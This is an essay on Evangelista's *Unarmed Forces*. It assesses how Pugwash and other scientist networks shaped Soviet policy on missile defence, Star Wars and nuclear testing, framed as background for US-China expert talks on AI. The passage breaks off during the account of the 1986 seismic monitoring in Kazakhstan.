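# Matthew Evangelista's Unarmed Forces and the case for US-China expert dialogues on AI

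## What Unarmed Forces argues

*Unarmed Forces: The Transnational Movement to End the Cold War* is a 1999 book by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University. The book examines who or what changed Soviet security policy between the 1950s, under Nikita Khrushchev, and the early 1990s, when Boris Yeltsin was president of Russia. Evangelista gives much of the credit to scientists, physicians and peace researchers from East and West who worked together but held no power over that policy. He follows nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from one leader to the next, and concludes that these people at times played a crucial role in steering Moscow towards moderate rather than hard-line responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Advocates of private talks between American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence often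 cite the same history.

Political scientists call such a group a transnational network, meaning people outside government who work together across borders to change what governments do. The definition fits the Soviet members badly. Price (2003) reviewed Evangelista's book and six others in the article *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, and pointed out that Soviet scientists could hardly count as private citizens, since the state employed all of them. They also needed the Communist Party's permission to attend a meeting abroad.

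### Pugwash and Track II dialogue

The meetings that Evangelista studied are early examples of Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries. (Talks that officials also attend in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5.) The best-known series is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, asking scientists of all political persuasions to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had also signed the manifesto, led the organisation for much of its history and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

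Under Pugwash's rules, scientists attended as individuals and spoke for no government. In his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista described how loosely this rule was followed. The Chinese government controlled its delegation in the interest of the state. Some American delegates stayed in close contact with the White House, which made them more credible to their foreign counterparts. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred some government arms control advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Hawks on both sides distrusted Pugwash. American critics called it a Communist front, and Soviet critics said it served Western imperialism.

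The book's other main network is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeny Chazov founded it in 1980, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces* in *Physics Today*, also mentions Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators. In the 1980s, the main Soviet partner of American arms control scientists was the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group within the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

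### How an outsider's idea becomes Soviet policy

When political scientists first wrote about transnational relations in the 1970s, they expected outsiders to matter mostly in democracies, and mostly on subjects other than war and peace. On that view, outsiders should have had very little influence on a secretive one-party state's decisions about nuclear weapons. Evangelista chose to study the Soviet Union partly for that reason, as he explained in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), a chapter that preceded the book.

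Evangelista's explanation rests on domestic structure, meaning how centralised a state is and how open it is to outside ideas. He developed the theory over several years with the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen. In a centralised state, very few people make decisions, and outsiders have very few ways to reach them. The Soviet Union had no competitive elections or independent press through which outsiders could apply pressure, so most of their proposals failed early. But an idea that reached the top leader and persuaded him could become policy quickly, because nobody else had the power to stop it.

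In a more open state like the United States, by contrast, a scientist can try Congress, a newspaper, a friendly official or a court, and somebody will usually listen. But each controls only a small part of the decision, and opponents can appeal to them too. Price quotes Evangelista as writing that fragmented states "have difficulty implementing the new policies".

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) describes how American scientists arranged in the 1980s to monitor Soviet nuclear testing with seismic equipment. They needed their own government to grant export licences and visas for Soviet visitors. Most senior officials in Washington were unenthusiastic, but this had little effect because middle- and low-level bureaucrats made many of the decisions under standing rules. The export of sensitive technology, which might have caused a political fight, went rather smoothly, but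 the visas ran into trouble.

Somebody in Moscow had to take the idea to the leadership. Scholars of American politics use the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who push a proposal until a government adopts it, and in the Soviet system such people needed to have access to the leadership already. Chazov had it because he was a doctor to the Kremlin. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Committee of Soviet Scientists, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. The space scientist Roald Sagdeev told Evangelista in an interview that by 1989 he was reporting directly to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Men like these heard foreign colleagues' arguments at conferences and could repeat them in meetings closed to foreigners.

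Access to a leader was still not enough if he was content with his existing policy. Evangelista therefore adds the concept of a policy window, a period when leaders are already looking for a new policy and will listen to proposals. A crisis, an obvious failure or a change of leader can open one, and the clearest example is Gorbachev's coming to power in March 1985. Price draws a further condition from the book, that leaders must care about their country's reputation abroad. The theory is therefore much more modest than the book's subtitle, because scientists could keep an idea ready for years without any effect on policy until a leader wanted it.

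Evangelista could also check a prediction of the theory against the opening of the Soviet system from 1989, when the Communist Party lost its monopoly and rival parties, informal movements and a freer press appeared. In *The paradox of state strength* he found that scientists who favoured disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less effective in getting them adopted. He had made the same point in a conversation that Spencer wrote down in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Before about 1989 civilians had difficulty reaching the top leaders, but ideas that caught on there became policy. Afterwards Gorbachev lost control, other pressures crowded in, and civilian experts found it harder to have the same influence. By the same logic, a state that becomes more centralised should let in fewer ideas and act faster on those it accepts, provided that a policy window is open.

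The timing fits the theory, but so much else changed in those years, including the end of the Soviet Union, that it is hard to tell whether domestic structure was the cause.

### The evidence from Moscow

Evangelista did his research in the early 1990s, when Moscow's archives had become unusually accessible. He used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. For example, papers from 1960 show that Rotblat wrote to the Academy on 5 January proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. On 26 January the Academy's president and a colleague wrote to the Central Committee proposing to send a delegation. The Party's Secretariat had the matter on its agenda on 23 February. Papers like these show who asked whom for what, and when, but it is much harder to tell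 from them whether anyone in the Kremlin changed his mind as a result.

Some of the documents were also written to persuade. In the 2019 review forum, Evangelista singled out a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash as particularly valuable. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had a strong incentive to overstate the group's achievements.

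According to Spencer, Evangelista said in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. He filled the gaps with memoirs and interviews. He interviewed Velikhov, Sagdeev, Rotblat and Lown, who had all taken part in the events and might be expected to think well of their own influence. He also interviewed Georgy Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister who had opposed some of Gorbachev's concessions, and used the memoir Kornienko wrote with Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the former chief of the general staff. Evidence that the scientists mattered is stronger when a sceptic like Kornienko confirms it.

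The same difficulty affects more recent work. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, Knight (2026) traces the ideas of Lutz Unterseher, a West German analyst who wanted armies restructured for defence, to Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers. Knight concludes that these ideas likely helped to shape one of Gorbachev's most consequential decisions. In 2018, Unterseher had published his own recollections of his contacts with Soviet analysts and diplomats before Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in December 1988. It is fairly easy to show that an idea passed from one person to another, but harder to show that a decision would have been different without it, and a participant's memory can rarely settle that question.

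Evangelista addresses this problem mainly by comparing cases. He explained in *The paradox of state strength* that he designed the book to include issues with and without active transnational networks, periods with and without a policy window, and both moderate and non-moderate outcomes. The book therefore includes failures, such as nuclear testing under Leonid Brezhnev, which it covers in a chapter titled "Nothing More to Talk About". Price sees some merit in the common complaint that scholars of activism do not examine failures, but it applies less to Evangelista than to most of them.

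The largest gap in the book's evidence is on the American side. Evangelista set out to measure influence on Moscow, and he reports much less about influence on Washington, even though an arms agreement needs both governments. He does give three American members of the disarmament network much of the credit for President Clinton's 1993 reversal of earlier policy on nuclear testing, but he doesn't compare American presidents as he compares Soviet leaders.

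### Why the Cold War ended

Unarmed Forces disputes the popular explanation that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War by military pressure. In the version that Abrams sets out and calls "conservative mythology", Reagan's arms build-up and his plan for a space-based missile shield, nicknamed "Star Wars", threatened to bankrupt the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev gave way. Evangelista's evidence suggests that hard-liners in each capital used the other side's belligerence to justify their own policies, and that a Soviet reformer who made a concession and got nothing back risked his position. Scientists helped to break this pattern by continuing to talk when their governments did not. American pressure may still have mattered, since a threat can push a leader to look for a new policy even if the policy he then picks is conciliatory.

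Other scholars emphasize Gorbachev himself. He was committed to reform at home, open to experts and, on some accounts, without settled views on security, so he learned by trying things. Evangelista can accept most of this, because his theory requires a receptive leader. He adds that the networks were a source of Gorbachev's particular policies. The networks mattered less if Gorbachev would have arrived at those policies without them.

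Soviet economic decline is an alternative explanation that is harder to answer. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) accept that new ideas were circulating and that leaders took them up, but they object that both developments largely reflected material pressure. The crisis that opened the policy window was in important respects economic. The more clearly the economic situation pointed to a specific response, the less it mattered which expert proposed it, since any other expert would have proposed something similar. On this view, Evangelista could describe the meetings and memoranda accurately and still be wrong about what caused the change.

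Brooks and Wohlforth support this by comparing the Soviet Union's decline with that of other modern great powers. They add that the changing structure of global production, a pressure earlier writers had mostly overlooked, gave Moscow a reason to seek engagement with the West. They also look at the Soviet "old thinkers", conservative officials who felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. This evidence is well chosen, because if even such officials came to accept retreat, the ideas seem less necessary to explain it. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that material incentives never fully determine a decision, and they thank Evangelista for his comments on the article. The two sides disagree about how much room for choice the economy left.

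The book appeared before their article, so it doesn't answer it directly, but it does contain evidence for an answer. Price notes that Evangelista reports cases where scientists told leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still profoundly influenced policy. This counts against the suspicion that politicians merely used scientists to justify decisions they had already made. A failing economy is also a good reason to spend less on tanks, but it doesn't obviously explain specific decisions such as letting American scientists set up seismometers near a nuclear test site.

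In a later chapter on why the Cold War ended, Evangelista added a comparison with Khrushchev, who began a major reduction of conventional forces in the mid-1950s. The Soviet economy was growing fast then, so decline cannot be a necessary condition for Soviet retrenchment. But Khrushchev did want the money and manpower for civilian uses, and the comparison does not show how much decline mattered thirty years later. Brooks and Wohlforth seem strongest on the overall Soviet retreat, which was large and saved a great deal of money. Evangelista's case is better for narrower decisions that saved little and that the military disliked.

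Evangelista has stated the thesis with varying confidence. In 1999 he wrote that the networks that tried to tame the Russian bear "were ultimately successful". In *Transnational organizations and the Cold War* (2010) he conceded that their role may seem minor beside that of leaders, armies and economies, but held that much evidence suggests they helped keep the Cold War from turning hot.

### Reception and later research

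Evangelista's curriculum vitae (2017) lists two awards for *Unarmed Forces*: the Marshall Shulman Book Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies in 2000 and the Jervis-Schroeder Prize of the American Political Science Association in 2001. Andrew Bennett, in *Slavic Review*, thought its most important theoretical contribution was to show that transnational actors can affect security issues, contrary to standard models. The reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* called it "smart, well-argued, and unassuming". Abrams also praised it highly, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to found the physicians' organisation whose influence the book defends.

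Historians have since studied the subject in more detail than Evangelista could. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2019) collects studies of Pugwash in individual countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China. In the 2019 review forum, Evangelista welcomed this kind of work and said its detail about the national groups went far beyond what he had accomplished. Even on the Soviet Union, he wrote, research by David Holloway, Geoffrey Roberts, Fabian Lüscher and several Russian scholars provides "a much richer story than I was able to tell".

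## Missile defence, from the 1972 treaty to Star Wars

Evangelista devotes four chapters of *Unarmed Forces* to missile defence, meaning anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders were keen on such systems at first. *Pravda Told the Truth* (Tigay 2012) describes how Soviet marshals and the arms industry lobbied for them, and how a Soviet interceptor destroyed a missile over Kazakhstan on 4 March 1961, the first successful test by any country. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty in which it gave up most of what the marshals had wanted. Evangelista attributes the reversal in good part to an argument that Soviet scientists heard from American colleagues.

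### The strategic stability argument

The argument against missile defences is that they speed up the arms race and reward striking first in a crisis. Most people find this odd at first, because defences, unlike other weapons, seem harmless.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. One of them builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. If the rival attacks with all 1,000 missiles, 800 warheads get through, and the defence has made little difference. But if the country with the defence strikes first, its rival has only 200 missiles left for retaliation, and the defence stops them all. The defence is therefore useful mainly to a country that starts the war. Because both governments can work this out, the defended country is tempted to strike first in a crisis, and its rival, expecting that, has a reason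 to fire before it loses its missiles.

The rival's cheapest response is to build more missiles. With 1,200, it would have 400 left after the same attack, and 200 would get past the defence. The first country may then add interceptors or missiles of its own, leaving both countries with bigger arsenals but no safer. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who helped take the argument to the Soviets, added that such defences could never have seriously protected cities because there were too many ways around them. But a planner on the other side would still have to assume that they might work.

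All this holds only if a country's safety depends on its ability to retaliate. Soviet strategists in the early 1960s instead planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. The historian David Holloway has traced how Soviet strategy shifted during that decade towards deterring an attack by keeping enough weapons to retaliate. Scientists may have encouraged the shift, but much of the pressure for it came from the military.

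### How the argument reached Moscow

Gell-Mann, Carl Kaysen and Jack Ruina presented a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles at a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964. Kaysen had just left his post as deputy national security adviser, and Ruina had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. As a courtesy, they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation first. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, part of a 1997 interview, Gell-Mann described the breakfast that followed. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the delegation and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, called the paper "completely crazy". He said people in Moscow recognised him from his pictures and asked what Soviet science could do about American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he said that a Soviet government that refused to defend them would not get a single vote at the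 next election.

That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, in the Soviet Union. In another part of the interview, published by the oral history archive Web of Stories, he recalled that Millionshchikov, who had no role at the conference, walked from table to table in the cafeteria until he found him. Millionshchikov reminded Gell-Mann of the paper, said "Well, it's not so crazy", and went back to Moscow.

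Gell-Mann was recalling this 33 years later, and his dates were not always right. But Evangelista reports the same change of mind, and the Americans who saw Millionshchikov before and after it credited informal meetings held in between. It makes sense that the smaller meetings did more than the conferences, since most Soviet delegates in India were, according to Gell-Mann, "pretty much afraid to open their mouths". Pugwash had made the smaller meetings possible by introducing the scientists to one another, and it later produced a regular bilateral offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Joseph Rotblat told Metta Spencer, in *The impact of Pugwash*, that the early meetings were largely a process of education, and he named missile defence as a case where one could see this happening.

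Soviet scientists then had to persuade their government. The American physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* in 1989 that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, "helped bring their government around". Evangelista shows that senior academicians had ways to reach Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of the government's arms control commission, and that the leadership was paying attention. At a Pugwash conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the study group that December.

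Formal negotiations began in 1969, and the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around the capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, and barred both from defending their whole territory. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Would Moscow have signed anyway?

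Some of this account is well supported. American scientists changed the minds of influential Soviet scientists, above all Millionshchikov. But the Americans arrived with the argument already made, so the two groups did not work out a new policy together in the way that promoters of Track II dialogue sometimes hope.

It is less certain that the Soviet scientists needed Pugwash to persuade them. Some Soviet opponents of missile defence never attended it and reached their view by thinking about the technology and reading American publications, but Evangelista regards these people as unusually independent. American articles discussed missile defence in terms of American interests, and Soviet readers had good reason to distrust them. A colleague they had met several times could explain why limits would also suit the Soviet Union, and could answer objections. On balance, the meetings probably changed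 views that reading alone would not have changed.

The evidence is much weaker that the scientists changed their government's decision. There is very little record of any scientist appealing directly to a leader. Soviet secrecy could explain the gap, but a gap is not evidence. Soviet officials did come to use the strategic stability argument, in public and in private talks with Americans. They may have believed it, or they may have adopted the other side's language to show that they were ready to negotiate. They could also have heard it from American officials. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, recalled that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, raised the subject with Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. (Gell-Mann placed the meeting in 1965, but it took place in 1967.)

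The main alternative explanation is that Soviet leaders already doubted the technology and wanted an agreement. Missile defences were extremely expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by putting several warheads on each missile. If Brezhnev's advisers had concluded that no useful system was possible, Moscow would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban, whether or not anyone in the Kremlin cared about strategic stability. Tigay found in the official records of the negotiations that Soviet diplomats stressed above all that the treaty must treat the two countries as equals. That fits a government whose main aim was recognition as a superpower. In the slides for a 2023 lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista himself listed rough equality in weapons and the cost of the arms race among the other influences on cooperation.

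Evangelista replies in the book that much misguided optimism about the technology survived in Moscow, and that none of the other motives was decisive. If he is right about the optimism, the scientists' warnings look crucial, because a government that expects a weapon to work doesn't give it up just to improve relations. The surviving evidence doesn't show which view of the technology prevailed among the leaders, and the two accounts seem about equally likely, so the scientists deserve at most about half the credit for the treaty. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that Moscow might have accepted limits without the scientists but would have been less likely to propose broad ones itself.

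In his 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty. According to Evangelista, he also listed the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and SALT I, the package of strategic arms agreements that included the ABM Treaty. The list is so long that it is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence on any one agreement. Kubbig (1998), a German study based on sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, found that Pugwash was historically significant as a place to communicate, but that its influence had limits.

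Admirers of Track II dialogue count the treaty among its greatest successes. A case chosen for its success can't show how often such talks succeed, and most of them may achieve nothing. The case is still worth studying because it shows in detail how influence could work, and because the size of the biggest success matters if a few big successes account for most of the value of unofficial talks. Pugwash would also be an obvious choice whatever its results, since it was among the largest and longest series of its kind. But only the importance of the decision can justify calling it a big success, because the evidence that the decision would have been different without the talks remains weak.

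The treaty's benefits were also mixed. In 1972 neither country was close to building a defence against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after the treaty. The treaty probably did more to improve relations between the two governments than to limit their arsenals. Both had accepted, at least outwardly, that defences could be dangerous and that deterrence made sense, which made later negotiations easier.

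### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced Star Wars, the research programme later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He wanted weapons, many of them in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Soviet physicists were puzzled, because Americans had spent the 1960s persuading them that missile defence was a bad idea.

That spring Evgeny Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He had taken over the fusion programme from Artsimovich and the vice-presidency of the Academy from Millionshchikov, the two men who had argued for the ABM Treaty. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute and later succeeded Velikhov as chairman; Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a popular science programme on television; and Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military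 historian. Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, about arms control. He also wanted to reopen the old debate with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would try to convince Washington through American scientists.

The committee wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, answered directly. Its chairman was von Hippel, and its director, Jeremy Stone, had made five trips to Moscow before 1970 to press for what became the ABM Treaty. Their reply appears in von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They wanted the treaty "strengthened rather than weakened", and called it the "fulcrum"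 for any new limits on offensive weapons. The federation was then invited to Moscow and sent a delegation in November 1983, even though it had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

The committee then studied how the Soviet Union should respond. Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a group that advised against copying the American programme and recommended an "asymmetric response" of cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, faster-burning rockets and missiles that spin so that a laser cannot heat one spot for long. They took their descriptions of American weapons from magazines like *Aviation Week* and did their own rough calculations. They also published the results, which nobody in the Soviet Union had previously done for possible future weapons. According to von Hippel, angry citizens wrote in to demand that the group be prosecuted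 for telling the Americans how Moscow would defeat Star Wars.

Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible". He thought it mattered more in Moscow, where it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to choose countermeasures over a Soviet Star Wars. Velikhov gained access to Gorbachev in December 1984, when he accompanied him on a trip to Britain. In September 1985, after advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev, Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that effective missile defence was "sheer fantasy".

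### What the Soviet archives show

The participants' account leaves out a large Soviet programme to match Star Wars. The Soviet leadership approved it on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power and two months before the *Time* interview appeared. Pavel Podvig reconstructed the decision in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The programme had two groups of projects, one for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case deployment became necessary.

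The scientists had given their advice well before this. Besides the public committee, Velikhov had chaired an official commission for the defence industry, which found that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The military also ran its own studies. Podvig found that none of these sceptical reports stopped the industry from getting its programme. Some internal reports may have helped the industry, because they recommended further research on beam weapons. Soviet experts did not need Americans to make them sceptical, since a long Soviet project to shoot down warheads with lasers had failed and ended in 1978.

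Moscow began to pursue countermeasures seriously only after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for ways to defeat an American shield, and it received detailed plans in July 1987. They included shorter engine burns, rotating missiles, better decoys and weapons to attack satellites. The committee had recommended much the same measures three years earlier. Most used proven technology and cost relatively little. Podvig concludes that these plans gave the leadership the confidence to proceed with cuts.

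The scientists were right early, but it took a disappointing summit and engineering plans from the defence industry to get the government to act on their idea. Podvig's study is not entirely independent of the scientists. It appeared in *Science & Global Security*, a journal that von Hippel and Sagdeev helped to found, and von Hippel helped to edit it. But the study gives the scientists less credit than they give themselves, so this connection is a reason to trust it more.

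The same papers also count against the idea that Star Wars bankrupted the Soviet Union. Most of the projects approved in 1985 already existed, and many never got past the planning stage. The cost of military programmes became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. Brooks and Wohlforth's economic explanation therefore does not explain this decision well, although Podvig agrees that the general burden of military spending worried Soviet leaders a great deal.

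The evidence that the scientists influenced Soviet policy is stronger for a smaller decision. In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space. Von Hippel traces both steps to talks between Velikhov's group and American physicists, including Richard Garwin, who had helped write a model treaty. Podvig, who relies partly on Evangelista, also describes the move as partly a reaction to the scientists' efforts. The test halt was still hampering the modernisation of a Soviet anti-satellite system in 1989.

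### The 1987 decision

Until early 1987 the Soviet Union refused to reduce its nuclear missiles unless the United States accepted limits on Star Wars. Reagan would not accept any, so the talks stalled.

Stone had argued against this condition in Moscow in April 1985. According to Evangelista, Stone told his hosts that "if both sides go ahead with disarmament, there can be no Star Wars". He expected US political support for the programme to collapse once cuts were under way, but to survive if talks were deadlocked. His advice was valuable because he understood Congress. Over the next two years Congress became more sceptical, partly because of criticism from Garwin and other American scientists. It limited SDI to research and rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, so the programme began to look less threatening.

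In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote him a memo urging him to separate missile cuts from Star Wars. That month Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, argued for this publicly at a forum of scientists that Velikhov had organised in Moscow, saying that Star Wars would collapse under its own weight. Within weeks Gorbachev did so for medium-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

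Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, calls the story that credits Sakharov "mythology". Sakharov had been out of weapons work since 1968 and had returned from exile only weeks earlier. Yakovlev, a member of Gorbachev's own circle, gave Gorbachev the same advice in a memo. Stone had offered it almost two years before either of them, so the idea was available in Moscow early, but this doesn't show that Yakovlev got it from Stone.

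Westwick also points out that the 1987 decision covered only medium-range missiles. Moscow continued to link cuts in long-range missiles to Star Wars until 1989. He attributes this partly to a Soviet fear, barely noticed by Americans at the time, that lasers in orbit could strike targets on the ground almost instantly. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had helped spread this fear. Its 1984 report, which showed how cheaply Moscow could defeat a space shield, also had a chapter on attacking the ground from space and warned that beam weapons would be especially effective in a first strike. Soviet officials could use the report to argue for either ignoring Star Wars or resisting it.

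Changes in Soviet internal politics also weakened the institutions that had insisted on opposing SDI. Gorbachev replaced much of the defence ministry's leadership in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in 1988. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally dropped the condition for long-range missiles at a meeting in Wyoming in 1989. According to Westwick, he did so without the approval of the agency heads who normally settled Soviet positions on arms control.

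## Nuclear testing and inspection, from Khrushchev to Gorbachev

Scientists' work on nuclear testing is easier to trace than their work on missile defence. They could only make arguments about missile defence, but some of them took instruments to the Soviet Union and collected evidence about testing.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. Seismometers can detect underground explosions thousands of kilometres away, but small ones are hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), President Kennedy's military chiefs pressed him to insist on at least five or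 six visits a year. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own hard-liners, would accept no more than two or three. American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviets could muffle a test by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern, a figure that von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated.

### Khrushchev's test ban

Khrushchev announced a unilateral test moratorium in March 1958. President Eisenhower agreed to join it five months later, and the two governments began negotiations. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but the negotiations eventually led to the treaty.

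Scientists were involved from early on. Communist Party papers cited in *The paradox of state strength* show that in August 1957, a few weeks after the first Pugwash conference, the Party's Secretariat was considering an international conference of scientists on ending nuclear tests. In January 1960 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked to publish a statement by the Soviet scientists at the official test ban talks. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed getting around the inspection dispute with sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", which would record tremors on Soviet soil without foreign staff. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The Americans thought three far too few, and the following summer the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of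 the ban.

In his 2023 slides, Evangelista lists restraints on nuclear testing among the movement's "successes and partial successes". The 1963 treaty seems to be a partial success, because the scientists gave Khrushchev a proposal he could use but the treaty didn't include it. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, and public alarm about radioactive fallout gave both leaders a good reason to want such a ban.

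### Where Gorbachev's moratorium came from

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. Reagan refused, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

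According to Abrams's summary of Evangelista, the idea was at least partly the work of outside individuals and groups and did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. Unarmed Forces assesses the roles of Pugwash, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and Parliamentarians for Global Action.

The best-documented case involves another group, the Center for Defense Information in Washington, whose deputy director was a retired admiral. In 1984 it proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan, and a State Department official turned it down. On 18 January 1985 it wrote to Konstantin Chernenko, then the Soviet leader, to propose a moratorium. The reply came in April, a month after Gorbachev had taken over, when the Soviet ambassador brought an unsigned telegram to the Center's office. Two days later the Soviet news agency Tass said that Moscow had agreed, at the Center's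 urging, to stop testing on 6 August. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* pointed out that the telegram and the Tass report differed. Tass seemed to promise a halt whatever the Americans did, but according to the telegram the halt "could" take effect if other nuclear powers accepted it.

This is good evidence that the Center influenced the timing. It is weaker evidence that Gorbachev would otherwise have gone on testing, because Moscow had an interest in crediting an American group. FBIS (1986), a US government agency that monitored foreign media, judged that Gorbachev's August 1986 extension of the testing moratorium was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Gorbachev also had Khrushchev's moratorium as a precedent, and he felt strongly about nuclear weapons. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Zubok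 describes Gorbachev's "inner moral repugnance" at them and his lack of interest in their technical details. He hardly needed outsiders to convince him that testing was bad, though their suggestions about what to do may well have been necessary.

American officials had a more cynical explanation, that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could pause without losing much. The US Energy Department's count of Soviet tests gives this some support, since it rose from nine in 1983 to 17 in 1984. But the explanation doesn't account for a pause of more than eighteen months, during which the Americans kept testing.

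### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Reagan administration said that it needed to test new weapons and that nobody could verify a test ban. Officials also hinted that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 for the centenary of the physicist Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, paid for by people worried about nuclear war. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. On a bus back to the hotel, he told Frank von Hippel that Moscow might let a Western group check the test site. Von Hippel offered to look for one.

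He found three candidates, and in May 1986 he and Velikhov brought them to a workshop at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One, Parliamentarians for Global Action, could monitor a moratorium only if both countries observed it. Another, the seismologist Jack Evernden, worked for the US Geological Survey, which the administration would not allow to take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Its nuclear specialist, the physicist Thomas Cochran, proposed jointly run seismic stations around the main test sites of both countries.

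Velikhov sent his visitors to Leningrad for the weekend while he lobbied for permission. He got "sort of half a blessing", von Hippel told Spencer in 1995 (*von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*). Velikhov then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, and urged the Americans to come back within about a month.

They nearly managed it. The NRDC raised $1 million from foundations. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist who had designed a monitoring system for the Parliamentarians, recruited a team led by Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Scripps had equipment ready for a trip elsewhere. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and put portable seismometers on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site. Later it built three stations around the site, with instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise.

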